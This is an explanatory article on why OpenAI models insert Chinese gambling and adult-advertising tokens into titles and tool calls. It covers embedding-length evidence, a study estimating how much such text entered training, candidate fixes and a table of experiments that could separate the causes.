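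In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke measured the length of each token's input embedding in the open model. About 936 entries had lengths of around 2, and most of these were reserved entries or bytes that ordinary text never contains. By contrast, many gambling and adult phrases had some of the longest embeddings among entries with non-English characters, at about 200, which is close to common words such as " code", at 244. A Thai phrase for an oath of allegiance, which appears in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's log, also had a long embedding.

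Finke then asked GPT-5, its smaller versions and the two open models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens and name their language, four times each. The models reliably recognised some phrases and never recognised others, while Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, always answered correctly. A model can't see the characters inside a single token, so it must have learned about the recognised ones in training. This is better evidence than vector length, which a commenter on Finke's post called a proxy for many different factors. The commenter also noted that the argument from length assumes separate input and output tables. The two analyses suggest that the tables are separate, because the lottery phrases could hardly have some of the longest and some of the shortest vectors in a single table.

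Ordinary training does not easily explain why a token would have a long input embedding and a short output embedding, because the model must predict every token it reads. Post-training could explain the mismatch. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the model's answers, so phrases that appeared in prompts but not in answers would train only the input embeddings. Finke found that the recognised phrases tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub, some of them in lists of words to block. Such lists could have been in prompts, but there is no direct evidence that they were.

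Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose instead that the phrases were common in the early training text and absent from later stages. They examined a news page from mC4, a public collection of web text, and found one gambling token 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom of the page. Such pages list advertisements in a row, so a model could learn to follow one advertisement with another. This may explain why a log that contains one slogan often contains more, but it can't explain the first slogan, which follows ordinary text.

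Behavioural tests also suggest that GPT-4o has learned something about the polluted tokens, but less than about normal ones. It repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens correctly, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens, and explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of the normal ones. GPT-4-turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them.

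The study's estimate of how much advertising GPT-4o saw is less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated how common each phrase was from its token ID, since more common strings tend to merge earlier and get lower IDs. They concluded that pages mentioning one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into public text at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the performer's name got ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in OpenAI's vocabulary. But IDs reflect only the text used to build the tokenizer, and OpenAI may have cleaned the text before training the model.

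### Choosing what to repair

OpenAI could address any of several causes. 爱范儿 guesses that OpenAI already checks finished titles and regenerates the bad ones, which would explain why advertisements became rarer in September without disappearing. OpenAI could also block the model from writing the 773 polluted tokens, or train it to end its messages more reliably. Removing those tokens from the vocabulary would be a more thorough fix but would require training a new model. Willison notes that OpenAI has not confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the same tokenizer as the GPT-5 models.

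Filtering the advertisements is the easiest of these options, and it may be good enough for titles. In tool calls it could do harm, because the calls would still fail and customers would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 noticed the problem only because OpenAI's system flagged one of the responses. The customer in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* saw GPT-5.2 repeat a function's address, at the customer's expense, until a server restart stopped it.

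### Experiments that would separate the candidates

| Experiment | Who can run it | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bring GPT-OSS-120B to the point where a control token belongs, block that token and rank the rest | Anyone with suitable hardware | Slogans near the top would support the explanation based on short output embeddings; slogans near the bottom would count against it |
| Send one tool request with all four combinations of the two API settings | API customers | A difference would show whether one setting matters, or only both together |
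| Repeat a request after 1,000, 40,000 and 200,000 tokens of earlier text | API customers | A rising failure rate would make long context a contributing cause |
| Forbid the slogans and count all stray text | OpenAI, and customers where the API allows it | Other stray text in their place would point to a failure to end the message |
| Record every token's score where the stray text begins | OpenAI | A blocked control token would point to the serving software, and a low-scoring one to the weights |
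| Search the fine-tuning data for slogans and broken tool calls | OpenAI | Finding many would justify retraining without them |
| Check access records and compare the deployed weights with the originals | OpenAI | A mismatch would revive the idea of a breach |

The test on GPT-OSS-120B is the most useful one for outsiders, because they can run it without OpenAI's cooperation and the results could contradict the proposed explanation within a day. A positive result would apply only to that model, since GPT-5.2 may have quite different output embeddings, even with nearly the same vocabulary.

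Customers should also test each combination of API settings with streaming on and off, for a total of eight combinations. They should use a model version that still fails and count every kind of stray text. If they counted only advertisements, a change that replaced the slogans with Armenian text would look like a fix.

Recording the scores would do the most to identify the cause. If the serving software had blocked the control token, OpenAI could correct the blocking rule without changing the weights. If the token was available but scored too low, the engineers would have to look at training, and could search saved checkpoints for the stage where its score fell. OpenAI's support account has asked customers for the IDs of failed requests, which could help its engineers find and rerun them.
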